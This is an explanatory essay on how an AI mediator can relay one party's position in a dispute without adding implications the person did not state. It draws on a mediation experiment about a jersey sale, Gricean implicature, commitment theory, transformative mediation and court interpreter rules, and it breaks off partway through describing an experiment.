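# How AI mediators should represent a person's position without adding implications they did not state

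## What is at issue when one person's position is passed to another

People in a dispute often learn what the other side wants through a relay, which is a summary by a mediator, a lawyer, a friend or an AI system that reads the other side's messages. The writer of a relay has to decide how far to go beyond what the person said, because the writer can usually also see what the person hinted at, what their words imply and what they probably want. The other side will then bargain based on how the relay presents the person.

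A line from a mediation experiment shows the difficulty. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) staged a dispute between the buyer and the seller of a basketball jersey, each of whom had posted a bad review of the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer, while the seller and the mediator were people. The buyer wrote, "I can't remove my review without compensation." The buyer went on to ask for a partial refund, the removal of "your false review" and an apology, after which the two could "move forward".

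### Six kinds of content in one turn

| Kind of content | In the buyer's turn | Can the buyer disown it? |
|---|---|---|
| The words (said content) | "I can't remove my review without compensation" | Only by taking the statement back |
| Entailment | If no compensation comes, the review stays up | Not while the statement stands |
| Presupposition | The seller's review is false | Only by giving up the phrase "your false review" |
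| Implicature | With compensation, the buyer would take the review down | Yes, without contradiction |
| Unconsidered consequence | The buyer does not stand by the review | Yes; the buyer may never have thought of it |
| Guessed motive | Money matters more to the buyer than vindication | Yes; it is somebody else's theory about the buyer |

Said content is what a person's words state explicitly in their context. Allott (2018) points out in *Conversational implicature* that philosophers use "what is said" for three different things: the words uttered, a minimal proposition that a hearer gets by decoding them and settling ambiguities and references, and what the speaker asserts. Said content is the third, and identifying it requires context. In the buyer's line, for example, "can't" expresses a refusal, since the buyer could presumably delete the review at any time.

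Even a mediator who reports only what a person said has to interpret their words. The interpretation is usually beyond dispute, but a single word can be contested. Macagno and Walton (2017), in *Establishing Commitments Between Ambiguity and Misquotation*, discuss a California death-penalty case in which the judge told jurors not to be swayed by "mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy", among other things. The defendant argued that "mere" applied only to "sentiment", so the judge had told jurors to ignore all sympathy, even sympathy based on evidence about the defendant's character. The US Supreme Court rejected this reading because it would have made three days of favorable testimony a charade.

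An entailment is whatever must be true if what the person said is true. Here the entailment is that there is no removal without compensation, which is little more than the buyer's sentence stated the other way round.

According to Macagno and Walton, a speaker who presupposes something takes its truth for granted and assumes that the audience does too. When the buyer wrote "your false review", the buyer took it for granted that the review was false but could hardly have assumed that the seller agreed, because the reviews were part of the quarrel. The seller's next message accused the buyer of "submitting dishonest reviews". If the mediator repeats "false review", it passes on an accusation as though it were settled, but if it writes "your review", it drops an accusation that the buyer did make.

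The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* defines an implicature as something "meant, implied, or suggested distinct from what is said". The philosopher H. P. Grice, who coined the term, traced implicatures to what hearers expect of a cooperative speaker. Someone who says that a thing can't happen without payment usually means that payment would make it happen. The standard test is whether the speaker could withdraw the suggestion. Walczak's *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation* (2016) gives the Gricean position that a speaker can cancel a conversational implicature but cannot cancel what is said without contradiction. The buyer could consistently have added "and even then I might leave it up", whereas "But I'll take it down for nothing" would have contradicted the sentence before it.

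The fifth row of the table has to be inferred. One might think that a customer who regards a review as an honest warning to other shoppers would not sell its removal, so this buyer cannot really stand by it. *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments* (Walton and Macagno, 2019) calls this form of reasoning the argument from commitment. It starts from evidence that a person is committed to one proposition, P1, adds that people committed to P1 are generally committed to P2 as well, and concludes that this person is committed to P2. The paper attaches two critical questions to the argument. The first is what evidence shows that the person accepts P1, and whether any evidence points the other way. The second is whether this case might be an exception to the step from P1 to P2.

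The inference about the buyer is weak on both counts. Its P1, that the buyer would take the review down for money, is only an implicature. The step to P2 also has many exceptions, because people often settle complaints they believe in, either to get their money back or to end the dispute.

Unusually, the guessed motive can be checked, because Hale and Gratch gave the buyer fixed preferences that divided 100 points among the issues: 57 for getting a refund, 16 for having the seller's review withdrawn, 14 for keeping the buyer's own review up and 13 for an apology. The refund was worth more than everything else combined, so it was correct to guess that this buyer cared most about money. But that does not settle whether a mediator may pass the guess on. The buyer had not told the seller this, and a seller who knew it would have had good reason to hold out on the review and the apology.

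### What a small addition can cost

If the mediator had told the seller, "The buyer will remove the review for a refund," it would have reported more than the buyer said, though many people would accept this as a fair summary.

The buyer said the review would come down *only if* compensation arrived, which makes compensation a necessary condition. In the summary, a refund is sufficient, because the review will come down *if* one arrives. Neither statement implies the other, and the second is a promise. The summary also narrows "compensation" to a refund and omits the buyer's two other requests from the same message.

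The experiment's scoring rule gives a rough measure of this. A disputant's score is the sum, across all issues, of each issue's points multiplied by how far they got their way on it, with a partial refund counting as half. If the seller had met all three of the buyer's demands and the buyer had then taken the review down, the buyer would have scored 57.5, made up of 28.5 for the partial refund, 16 for the seller's review and 13 for the apology. After reading the summary, the seller might offer only a partial refund in exchange for the buyer taking the review down, which would score 28.5. The seller would think this offer met the buyer's demands, when it was worth about half as much to the buyer as meeting all three.

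This matters more in a negotiation than in a debate. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, observes that a commitment in a negotiation is a concession, a sacrifice of goods or services made to draw a comparable concession from the other side. It is more than an assertion that something is true. A mediator who announces that the buyer will remove the review in exchange for a refund has therefore made a concession on the buyer's behalf, possibly for nothing in return.

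The rest of the exchange also gives some reason for caution about the implicature. The mediator asked the seller to consider a refund if the buyer returned the jersey, a term that was not on the buyer's list. The seller offered a full refund on return and asked the buyer to take down the review and apologize. The buyer agreed to the return and refund, insisted that the "false review" be removed, and refused to apologize unless the seller admitted a mistake. It remained unclear whether the buyer's own review would now come down. The seller lost patience and the buyer walked away.

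### Commitments, stated and unstated

A commitment is a proposition or course of action that others may hold a person to because of what that person communicated. The philosopher Charles Hamblin made the idea central to the study of argument with his book *Fallacies* (1970). Walton and Johnson describe his model in *Editors' Introduction* (2011). Two participants take turns, and each has a commitment store, a running record of propositions. Their moves add propositions to the store, and retractions remove them. The store records what a participant has publicly accepted, which may differ from what they privately believe. Mackenzie, who attended Hamblin's seminar, notes in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (2011) that Hamblin preferred the word "accepted" to "believed" for this reason.

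Logic applies through the rules for the store. In Mackenzie's example, someone who has agreed that every human is mortal and that Socrates is human may not deny that Socrates is mortal, and must agree to it if asked, unless they withdraw one of the premises. So after the turn quoted above, the buyer's store holds the refusal to remove the review without compensation and what that refusal entails. It also holds the three demands as terms for moving forward and, presumably, the claim that the seller's review is false, since the buyer relied on it.

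It is harder to say whether the implicature is one of the speaker's commitments. Oswald, in *Commitment Attribution and the Reconstruction of Arguments*, argues that it is. On his account, a hearer who works out what a speaker meant thereby takes the speaker to be committed to it. The hearer has weaker grounds for doing this with implied content than with explicit content, but a speaker who leaves an implicature uncancelled can expect others to treat it as a commitment. By this reasoning, the seller would be entitled to assume that compensation would be enough. Oswald allows that hearers get this wrong, and describes a misunderstanding as a commitment attributed to someone who does not have it.

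The record of a person's commitments includes a consequence they didn't consider, or a motive someone guessed, only if somebody else adds it. A commitment that another person attributes by reasoning from what was said is an inferred commitment, and a mistaken one is troublesome to remove. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) explains that people resent retractions because they were counting on the commitment and need it to build a case. It gives the retort "You said so yourself!" and the denials that follow. A buyer whose mediator has promised too much ends up in the same quarrel over something the buyer never said, and the correction looks to the seller like backing out.

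Krabbe also separates assertions, which a speaker has to defend if challenged, from mere concessions, which the speaker lets the other side use without agreeing to argue for them. He considers demanding a defense of a mere concession a subtle form of straw man, a misstatement of someone's position that makes it easier to attack. The buyer's request for a partial refund could lead to this mistake. The buyer will settle for part of the money but has not claimed that it is all they are owed. If the mediator reports that "the buyer thinks a partial refund is fair," the buyer is left defending that claim.

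Every genuine commitment discussed so far has come from something the person communicated. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe thought this left too much out, and divided a person's store of commitments into a light side and a dark side. Light-side commitments are those a person openly takes on in the dialogue. Krabbe defines dark-side commitments as those that others can only surmise from the person's background or behavior, including what the person has said elsewhere. The person may also be unaware of them.

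Walton's example is a proposal by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, for a much larger national health-care system. Critics objected that real conservatives should be committed to keeping government out of services that private firms can provide. The objection had force even if the foundation had not stated that commitment in the discussion, because its general position raised the presumption that it held it. The critics' question was fair, but the foundation's defenders did not give the answer the critics had assumed. They replied that their conservatism had room for compassion.

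Walton would test a suspected dark-side commitment by asking the person, "Are you committed to this or not?" In the formal dialogue games he designed, if a player denies a commitment that is on their dark side, it moves at once to the light side, where the opponent can use it as a premise. Krabbe considers a rule that would stop a person from retracting such a commitment during the dialogue that brought it to light. These penalties make sense in a game, where the dark side is a definite list and a false denial can be detected. A mediator in a real dispute has no such list, and may be unable to tell whether a person is denying a commitment they truly have or correcting someone else's mistake about them. If someone asked the buyer, "So you don't stand by your review?", the buyer might well reply that every word of it is true and that they would still rather have the money.

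### Three situations

How much harm an unwarranted inference does depends on who is passing the position on, and for whom.

Either party to a mediation can object to a bad summary of their position if they see it, but they may not see it if the mediator talks to each side separately. A neutral mediator's summary also carries extra weight, because a seller has less reason to suspect a slant in it than in one written by the buyer's lawyer. But a mediator can be neutral between the parties and still have a strong interest in a deal. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the human mediators could earn a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 if the parties agreed and got none if either walked away. This gave them a reason to make each side sound a little more willing than it was. They could also see both parties' preference points, so they knew things about each side that the other had not heard.

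An assistant acting for one party owes that party loyalty and must at least not mislead the other side. If the buyer's assistant tells the seller, without authorization, that the buyer "will remove the review," it gives away something that belongs to the buyer, and the seller may reasonably believe the buyer made the offer. If the seller's assistant adds the same words when summarizing the buyer's message, it misleads its own client about what the buyer is offering. A hostile summary, such as "the buyer is selling their review," also misleads the seller, and the buyer may never see it.

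When a person is absent, nobody can ask them what they meant. Oswald describes this as a common problem for people who analyze arguments after the event. Unlike participants in the conversation, they often can't check a speaker's meaning, so they risk attacking a straw man. Walton and Macagno recount a bitter dispute that began in 1961, when the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper reviewed A. J. P. Taylor's *The Origins of the Second World War*. Trevor-Roper reported that, according to Taylor, western statesmen should have conceded all of Hitler's "modest demands". Taylor replied with an eleven-row table that set Trevor-Roper's versions beside his own sentences. The passage he set beside this claim criticized British statesmen for striking the wrong balance between firmness and conciliation, but it did not call the demands modest or recommend conceding them.

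Trevor-Roper replied that he was summarizing a thesis, which a reviewer has to draw from many passages, and that Taylor's inconsistencies made the thesis hard to identify. Walton and Macagno judge his reply weak overall but think he had a point about summaries. A book's argument may not appear in any single sentence, so a table of quotations can make an honest summary look worse than it is. Taylor at least was alive, famous and able to publish a rebuttal, whereas most people never learn that someone has summarized their views in their absence.

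### Four views

People disagree about how far a mediator may go beyond the buyer's words and still represent them fairly. One view is that the mediator should pass on only what the buyer said: they will not remove their review without compensation, and they want a partial refund, an apology and the seller's review removed. A second view is that the mediator should pass on what the buyer meant, including the hint that their review is open to negotiation. A third is that the mediator should restate the position in terms of the interests behind it or in its strongest form, for instance as a wish to be compensated for the loss and have an unfair accusation withdrawn. A fourth is that the mediator may draw any of these inferences but should pass one on only after the buyer has confirmed it.

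## First view: pass on only what was said

The strictest view is that a mediator should give the other side a person's own words, or words very close to them, and let the listener infer anything unstated.

Some mediators already work this way. Robert Bush and Joseph Folger developed transformative mediation in the 1990s, and the US Postal Service adopted it as the only method in its program for workplace conflicts. Most mediators aim for a settlement, but transformative mediators try to improve how the parties deal with each other, whether or not they settle. Bush and Folger (2010) argue in *Transformative Mediation* that conflict makes people feel weak and unsure of themselves, which makes them more hostile. People recover by making their own decisions at their own pace, and a mediator who pushes them takes that control away.

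These mediators use reflection more than any other technique. *Changing the Quality of Conflict Interaction* (Bush and Pope, 2002) describes how the mediator repeats what a party has just said in language close to the party's own, even when it is loud or hostile. The mediator does not soften the statement or turn anger into a request for change. The speaker can then expand on it, explain it or take some of it back, and the other party hears it again from a safer distance.

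Facilitative mediators, who work toward agreement, usually paraphrase instead. In response to the buyer's message about the jersey, a facilitative mediator might say, "You'd like to sort out the refund and the reviews." A transformative mediator might say, "You won't take your review down without compensation, and you want a partial refund, the false review gone and an apology." The paraphrase is easier for the seller to hear, but it leaves out the buyer's refusal, accusation and request for an apology.

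### A pilot study of reflection

Garcia and Cleven (2024), in *How Reflection Works in Transformative Dialogue/Mediation*, examined how a trained facilitator reflects what people say. They recorded one Zoom meeting of the steering committee of a non-profit that organizes community conversations about race. The five members were planning an event on race and trauma, not resolving a dispute, and all had taken part in conversations run this way before. The researchers transcribed the meeting, including pauses and false starts. Each then searched the transcript independently for reflections, and they agreed on 13.

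The facilitator, whom Garcia and Cleven call Nora, tended to reflect hesitant statements and let confident ones pass. She repeated some of the speaker's words, replaced others with related words and left some things out. The theory of reflection calls only for repetition, and Garcia and Cleven acknowledge that substituting and omitting contradict it to some extent. Speakers accepted 11 of the reflections and corrected two.

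One correction came from a member called Rena. She said that past events had brought rewards and this one probably would too, but that the group struggled every time with how to present the topic and gather an audience. She then asked how to "get there from here". Nora replied that the rewards were the easy part for Rena and the challenge was how to get there. Rena said "yep!", but when Nora added "how to present this topic", Rena steered her back to "how to get there from here". Rena had mentioned presenting the topic herself, but Nora gave it too much prominence. Even a mediator who uses only the speaker's words can get the emphasis wrong.

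Another member, Leo, said that African American men often don't want to admit to trauma. He wondered how to reach his peers, who needed somebody they were comfortable with to explain it to them. In reflecting this back, Nora suggested that Leo was perhaps a "role model" or "representative", though he had used neither term. He answered, "absolutely." Garcia and Cleven take his agreement as a sign that the reflection was accurate. It shows that he was happy with the reflection, but people may accept an addition because it flatters them.

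In the study, a trained facilitator added and dropped content while restating a single turn to the person who had just spoken. That person could correct her on the spot, but when a mediator carries messages between separate rooms, the speaker isn't there to correct the restatement. The study covered one facilitator in one meeting and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether reflection works better than paraphrase.

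### Who answers for an implication

A more general argument for this view is that people choose their words and can fairly be held to them, but what those words imply depends partly on the hearer, who may get it wrong. According to Müller (2020), in *Non-propositional meanings and commitment attribution*, Hamblin's work on commitment stores and Walton's 1996 account of the straw man both treat arguers as accountable only for explicit content. Müller links this to a similar position among followers of Grice, who hold that the hearer is responsible for drawing an implicature because the speaker can withdraw it without self-contradiction.

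In *The straw man fallacy*, Walton writes that a speaker's exact words, "quoted in proper context", should be the ultimate evidence of their position. He calls inferences that go beyond those words tentative, since the speaker may later rebut them. But he does not dismiss implied commitments, because he expects anyone judging whether an argument is a straw man to reconstruct the person's "stated and implied commitments". In their later work on misattributed commitments, Walton and Macagno distinguish strong commitments from weak ones.

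The principle is useful to a mediator even in this weaker form. Walton imagines an argument about pollution laws between Bob, a moderate environmentalist, and Arlene. She tells him that people like him want the planet as pristine as it was hundreds of years ago, and that he is therefore committed to eliminating all private property and industrial manufacturing. A mediator who passed on her version as Bob's position would leave him to defend claims he hadn't made. If the mediator quoted Bob instead, Arlene would have to present those conclusions as her own, and Bob could answer them.

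Müller objects that understanding explicit content also requires inference. If someone says of a party, "There wasn't enough drinks and everyone left early," hearers understand that the alcohol ran short and that the guests left because of it, though the sentence states neither. Müller concludes that there is no theoretical reason to hold speakers to explicit content and excuse them from the rest. This is a good argument against treating explicit meaning as certain, but it is less of a problem for a mediator, who can pass on the sentence itself and leave the inference to the listener.

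### Why people hint

People often have good reason to leave something unsaid. In *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), Pinker, Nowak and Lee analyze the case of a driver who has run a red light and is thinking of bribing the police officer. A corrupt officer will accept an open offer of $50, but an honest one will make an arrest, and the driver doesn't know which kind this officer is. The driver could instead say, "So maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here." A corrupt officer will take the hint. An honest officer may understand it just as well, but will only write the ticket because the remark wouldn't prove bribery in court.

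The table puts illustrative numbers on these outcomes, assuming that a bribe costs $50, a ticket $200 and an arrest the equivalent of $5,000, and that half of all officers are honest.

| The driver's move | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Offers a bribe openly | $50 | $5,000 | $2,525 |
| Hints at a bribe | $50 | $200 | $125 |

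The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *q* be the share of honest officers, and let *B*, *T* and *A* be the costs of a bribe, a ticket and an arrest, in rising order. Silence costs *T*, a hint costs *qT* + (1 − *q*)*B* on average, and an open offer costs *qA* + (1 − *q*)*B* on average. The hint costs least as long as there are some officers of each kind. The result does depend on honest officers waiting for a more explicit offer than corrupt officers do before they act. Pinker and colleagues think this is realistic, because an honest officer who arrests someone over an ambiguous remark risks a charge of false arrest. A driver can also start with an innocent remark and gradually become more direct, watching how the officer reacts.

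Their cases are bribes, threats and sexual overtures, but the reasoning extends to negotiation. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker argue more generally that speakers want to be able to deny what they meant when they don't know whether the hearer is cooperative or antagonistic. People in a dispute often don't know this about each other. When the buyer wrote that the review couldn't come down "without compensation", a seller who wanted a deal could treat this as an opening. A hostile seller could quote only a refusal, since the buyer had not offered to remove the review for money. If the mediator then says that the buyer will take the review down for a refund, the buyer loses that deniability.

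A mediator who spells out the buyer's hint takes away the buyer's choice to leave it unsaid. That is a loss even if the mediator read the hint correctly and the seller had already guessed it. According to Pinker and colleagues, people treat an explicit statement as certain but keep a little doubt about even the most obvious hint. An explicit statement also makes sense out of context, so others can repeat it accurately, and it creates common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the thing, knows that the other knows it, and so on. In their example, Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines. They can carry on as friends because neither is sure how much the other understood. If Harry had asked her outright to have sex, he could not have taken it back.

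Some hints do not deserve this protection, however. The same paper gives the example of a veiled threat, in which someone compliments a shopkeeper's store and adds that it would be a shame if anything happened to it. A mediator who repeated this without comment would help the speaker threaten the shopkeeper and deny it afterward. The argument works best for tentative offers, where spelling out the hint would mainly hurt the person who made it.

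### The court interpreter's rule

Court interpreters work under a strict version of this view. Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* (2025) requires them to interpret everything "without altering, omitting anything from, or adding anything to" what someone says, and without explanation. The rule covers remarks that are rambling, obscene or apparently mistaken. If a defendant shouts obscenities at a witness, the interpreter has to render them, even though this may damage the defense. Interpreters who need to explain something, such as a term with no equivalent in English, must ask the court's permission.

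Under the rule's commentary, interpreters should preserve tone and register and avoid word-for-word renderings that distort the meaning. This makes their job more like reflection than transcription. If a witness weeps, for example, the interpreter should sound sad but not weep.

An interpreter who notices that a witness has misspoken must pass on the mistake and leave the witness or the lawyers to correct it. A mediator who thinks a party has put something badly could do the same. But an assistant that condenses forty messages into a paragraph is no longer acting like an interpreter, even if it adds nothing of its own, because Florida Courts' *Code of Professional Conduct* (2016) also forbids interpreters to summarize.

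### How an accurate quotation can mislead

Suppose the mediator tells the seller only that the buyer wrote, "I can't remove my review without compensation." The quotation is accurate, and the seller learns from it that the buyer is refusing and wants money. The seller does not learn that the buyer would accept a partial refund, that the buyer also wants an apology and the seller's review removed, or that the buyer then offered to "move forward". From the quotation alone, the buyer seems to be using the review to extort money.

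The seller in Hale and Gratch's experiment saw the whole message and still came close to that reading, complaining that the buyer was posting dishonest reviews "and you want me to compensate you for that". If shown only the first sentence, the seller would have had even more reason to read it that way. Quoting only the second sentence would mislead in the other direction. The buyer would seem ready to make peace, and the seller would not learn that the buyer had refused to remove the review without compensation.

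In both cases the mediator communicates something without adding a word. People expect a summary to include whatever matters, so leaving out the buyer's offer implies that there wasn't one. The mediator creates this implication, but the seller will attribute it to the buyer. Selective reporting is also a familiar way to misrepresent an opponent. Oswald and Lewiński (2014) list selective quotation and taking words out of context among the ways to build a straw man, and Walton and Macagno (2011), in *Quotations and Presumptions*, describe manipulated quotation as a common tactic in argument.

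Defenders of the first view can reply that the mediator should show the original and quote enough context, which Walton already asks for with the phrase "quoted in proper context." In the buyer's case, this fully answers the objection because the message is two sentences long and the mediator can forward it. An AI assistant can also easily attach the original messages to any summary.

The reply works less well for sarcasm. Müller gives the example of someone who listens to a speech by Donald Trump and remarks, "At last, someone who truly speaks his mind!" A supporter would mean this as praise and an opponent as mockery. Quoting the remark in full and attaching the speech won't help a reader who doesn't know the commenter's politics. Somebody has to explain that the remark was sarcastic, which adds something the commenter didn't say.

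Ellipsis, where speakers leave out what their listeners can fill in, causes a similar problem. The answer "Somewhere in Delaware" makes sense if the mediator also quotes the question. Rena's "how to get there from here" is harder, because "there" refers to a successful event she had spent her whole turn describing. Nora could repeat the phrase because everyone in the meeting had just heard that description. To explain it to an outsider, she would have had to decide what "there" meant.

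Long exchanges are the hardest case. Bush and Pope want a summary to include every issue and have no agenda. This may be possible after ten minutes of conversation, with both parties present to object. After months of email, the mediator has to choose what to include, and a reader who asked for a summary may never open the attached originals. Even when reflecting a single turn, Nora left out Rena's point about gathering an audience. Garcia and Cleven consider the point peripheral, although they also say Rena called it a huge challenge. A mediator summarizing a long dispute makes many such choices, each based on a guess about what matters most to the person, and a rule against adding anything doesn't help the mediator decide what to leave out.

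## Second view: pass on what was meant, including what was implied

According to the second view, a mediator should report what a person meant, including what they implied. Leaving out an obvious implication can mislead the other side as badly as inventing one.

Suppose the mediator tells the seller that the buyer won't remove the review without compensation. The seller asks, "Would they take it down if I paid them?" and the mediator replies, "They didn't say." The reply is literally true, but the seller will take it to mean that the buyer gave no sign either way. If the seller then walks away, both sides get zero under Hale and Gratch's scoring.

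Courts have also had to decide whether exact words can misrepresent someone. *Reporting and Interpreting Intentions in Defamation Law* (Macagno, 2016) describes a suit by Frederick Price, a minister. The television network ABC had shown a clip of him saying that he lived in a 25-room mansion and owned a $6 million yacht. In the full sermon, he was speaking as an imaginary rich man who was spiritually unfulfilled, but the clip made him appear to be boasting. A district court dismissed the suit because the quotation was exact and Price really was rich. The appeals court disagreed because it compared the clip with what Price had meant in the sermon.

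### How the buyer's sentence implies an offer

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, started from the observation that people who talk to each other usually share some purpose. His cooperative principle asks each of them to contribute what that purpose requires at that point in the conversation. He made this more specific with four groups of maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
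- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

When a remark seems to break a maxim, hearers look for something the speaker could have meant that would make it cooperative. In Grice's example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and another person answers that the friend likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The mention of prison makes sense only if the speaker is suggesting something, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might steal.

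The same kind of reasoning leads from the buyer's words to an offer:

1. The buyer and seller are trying to settle a dispute, and the seller wants the review taken down.
2. The buyer says that the review can't come down without compensation. "I won't remove my review" would have been shorter and more informative, since it rules out removal in every case.
3. A buyer who intended to keep the review up regardless should have said so, under the maxim of quantity. The words "without compensation" would also have been irrelevant.
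4. So the buyer is presumably not refusing in every case, and compensation could make a difference.
5. The buyer controls the review and presumably knows what they would do. The seller can therefore conclude that the buyer would remove it if compensated.
6. The buyer can expect the seller to reason this way and does nothing to prevent it. The buyer's next sentence even encourages it, by listing terms on which the two could "move forward".

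Step 5 is the weakest, because the buyer may not have decided yet or may want to see an offer first. Without that step, the seller can conclude only that compensation *could* get the review removed.

The buyer's preset preferences fit the full conclusion, because even a partial refund was worth more to the buyer than keeping the review up. The seller couldn't see these preferences but could have reached the same conclusion from the message.

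### What the cancellation test shows

The offer passes the usual test for an implicature, because the buyer could have added "and I might not remove it even then" without contradiction. Passing the test doesn't entitle the mediator to ignore the offer, because the buyer chose not to block the inference. A mediator who tells the seller that the buyer "didn't say" in effect adds the missing disclaimer, and so gives the buyer a reservation they never expressed. If the buyer had included the disclaimer, the mediator would have to report that too.

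Some implicatures, which Grice called generalized, arise by default. "Some athletes smoke" normally suggests that not all of them do, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a speaker can add "indeed, all do" without contradiction. Other implicatures, which Grice called particularized, depend on the situation. He imagined a professor who writes in a letter of reference only that a student has excellent English and has attended tutorials regularly. In a job reference this suggests that the student isn't fit for the job, but in a school report it would be ordinary praise.

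The buyer's sentence carries its implication almost by default. "You can't get in without a ticket" normally implies that a ticket will get you in. But "You can't win the lottery without a ticket" doesn't imply that a ticket guarantees a prize, because everyone knows how lotteries work. The buyer's sentence is more like the first example, since the buyer decides whether the review comes down. What counts as enough compensation depends entirely on the context, including the list of demands that follows.

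The distinction affects how much a mediator needs to explain. Readers can usually infer a default implicature from the quoted words alone, so a seller who reads the buyer's exact sentence can work out the offer. A particularized implicature may be lost if the mediator quotes the words without describing the situation. If an assistant reports only that the professor "praises his English and his attendance", a hiring committee may count the letter in the student's favor. The assistant would need to explain that the professor wrote nothing else, or state what that omission suggests.

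### Choosing between interpretations

Hearers often have to choose between several interpretations of an utterance. Macagno and Walton describe this choice as an inference to the best explanation, with the utterance as the evidence. An interpretation is plausible, given what the hearer knows so far, if it explains the utterance better than any available alternative.

Evidence for an interpretation comes from four kinds of presumption: what people usually use such a remark for, what the words usually mean, what is common knowledge, and what this speaker values or wants. Specific presumptions tend to outweigh general ones. For example, if the professor is known to think references are useless, writing one at all may be a mark of respect.

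Buchanan and Schiller's *Meaning and Responsibility* argues that an assertion can make a speaker responsible for more than the literal meaning of their words, or for less. In one of its examples, a developer named Bresler bargained aggressively with the city council of Greenbelt, Maryland, and people at heated public meetings called his position "blackmail". He sued the local newspaper for reporting this. The word normally names a crime, but the US Supreme Court decided that the speakers were only complaining about his tactics. If the seller in the jersey dispute used the same word, a mediator who told the buyer "The seller accuses you of a crime" would misrepresent the seller by taking them literally.

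Macagno and Walton also discuss how strongly different kinds of content commit a speaker. If a man who can't find a necklace says, "I am sure that I have bought a necklace for my wife," he is strongly committed to having a wife, which he presupposes, and to having bought a piece of jewelry, which his words entail. He is less strongly committed to having bought it recently, which hearers fill in to complete what he said. He is least strongly committed to the implicature that he is looking for it.

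But they don't think this ranking can settle disputes, because context can make an implicature very hard to deny. If the man's father-in-law has just accused him of never buying her presents, he is clearly rejecting the accusation. Macagno and Walton conclude from a series of court cases that a speaker is committed to an implication if it is the only reasonable interpretation in context. *Playboy*, for instance, reported that torture had taken place in a Uruguayan police building where an American adviser, Adolph Saenz, had his office. Saenz sued, arguing that the article portrayed him as an accomplice. The court held that readers could instead conclude that he had been in a position to know about the torture, so the article did not commit *Playboy* to the accusation.

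A mediator therefore cannot always hold a speaker to the best interpretation of their words. The buyer is committed to the review being negotiable, because it is hard to find another reasonable explanation for mentioning compensation and then listing terms. But the buyer also made other demands, so a promise to remove the review for a refund alone is only one possible interpretation.

A speaker and a hearer may also understand the same words differently in good faith. In *Mind The Gap* (*Informal Logic*, 2025), Marchal holds that arguing changes what the participants are entitled and obliged to do, and that these changes depend on the speaker and hearer constructing an utterance's meaning together. The hearer's interpretation doesn't always match what the speaker meant, and Marchal uses the straw man as a case study to argue that this gap matters when judging whether someone has wrongly attributed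 a commitment. A companion article, *It's A Two-Way Street* (2025), distinguishes the speaker's meaning from the meaning speaker and hearer construct together.

If Marchal is right, even a reasonable inference by the seller doesn't determine what the buyer owes, especially when a mediator carries the messages and the buyer can't correct the inference. The mediator should therefore present an implicature as something the buyer conveyed, not as something the two sides agreed to.

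### The rule this view yields

On the second view, mediators should report an implicature if a reasonable hearer who knew the full context would draw it and the speaker would expect them to. They should not report any further consequences. Whether real hearers hold speakers to what they imply is a separate, empirical question.

The condition about the speaker comes from Grice's definition of implicature, which requires the speaker to think that the hearer can work out the implication. It stops a mediator from attributing to people whatever a clever listener could infer from their words. Macagno illustrates this danger with a *New Yorker* profile of Jeffrey Masson, former projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives. The profile quoted him as saying that he would have made Freud's house "a place of sex, women, fun". Masson had talked of holding great parties there and, in a passage that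 may not have been about the house, of how he and another analyst would "pass women on to each other". The Supreme Court found the published quotation materially different from what he had said. Macagno concludes that when words are ambiguous, a reporter may not turn something the speaker merely suggested into a commitment.

Under this rule, the mediator may tell the seller that the buyer's review seems negotiable. The mediator may not add that the buyer doesn't stand by the review or cares mainly about money. The buyer wouldn't expect the seller to draw either conclusion from the message, and attributing them to the buyer could create the kind of straw man that Walton and Macagno's nine-step test is designed to detect.

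### When people only partly cooperate

The main objection to this view is that Grice's reasoning assumes cooperation, and people in a dispute often hold things back. Grice was once attracted to the idea that his principle rested on something like a contract between speakers, but he admitted that quarrels didn't fit it comfortably. He also observed that people can share an immediate aim while their ultimate aims conflict, as when two people repair a car together though each plans to drive off and leave the other stranded. Similarly, two negotiators may both want a deal, but each gains by hiding how much they would concede.

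Cross-examination is a more extreme case. In an example Macagno and Walton discuss, a creditor's lawyer asked a film producer named Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." The answer was true, but it suggested that he had never had a personal account, though he had kept one in Geneva for nearly five years. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not perjury. Macagno and Walton explain that a witness under cross-examination is presumably trying to avoid damaging admissions without lying, so the lawyer couldn't rely on Bronston to cooperate.

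The Court said that a witness who had entered a store 50 times in a day, but answered "five" when asked how many times, might still be guilty of perjury, although the answer was technically true. That witness would have answered the question, whereas Bronston avoided it. The buyer in the jersey dispute was similarly evasive and never clearly answered the seller's later request to take the review down, so a mediator shouldn't report that the buyer agreed.

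Marty, Romoli and colleagues, in *Implicating in semi-cooperative contexts*, tested what people infer from a speaker who is openly withholding information. "June visited Frankfurt or Düsseldorf" normally suggests that she didn't visit both cities and that the speaker doesn't know which she visited. But when a game-show host says there is money in box 20 or box 25, contestants know that the host knows where it is. The researchers tested whether contestants would still infer that the money isn't in both boxes.

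In the first experiment, 202 people in the UK took part online. Some imagined choosing among 100 boxes, five of which contained a million dollars each. The host had told an earlier contestant that there was money in "box 20 or box 25" in one version, and in "box 20 or box 25, or both" in the other. That contestant had opened box 20 and won. Participants then chose between box 25 and any other box. Those who took the hint to mean that only one of the two boxes contained money should have avoided box 25.

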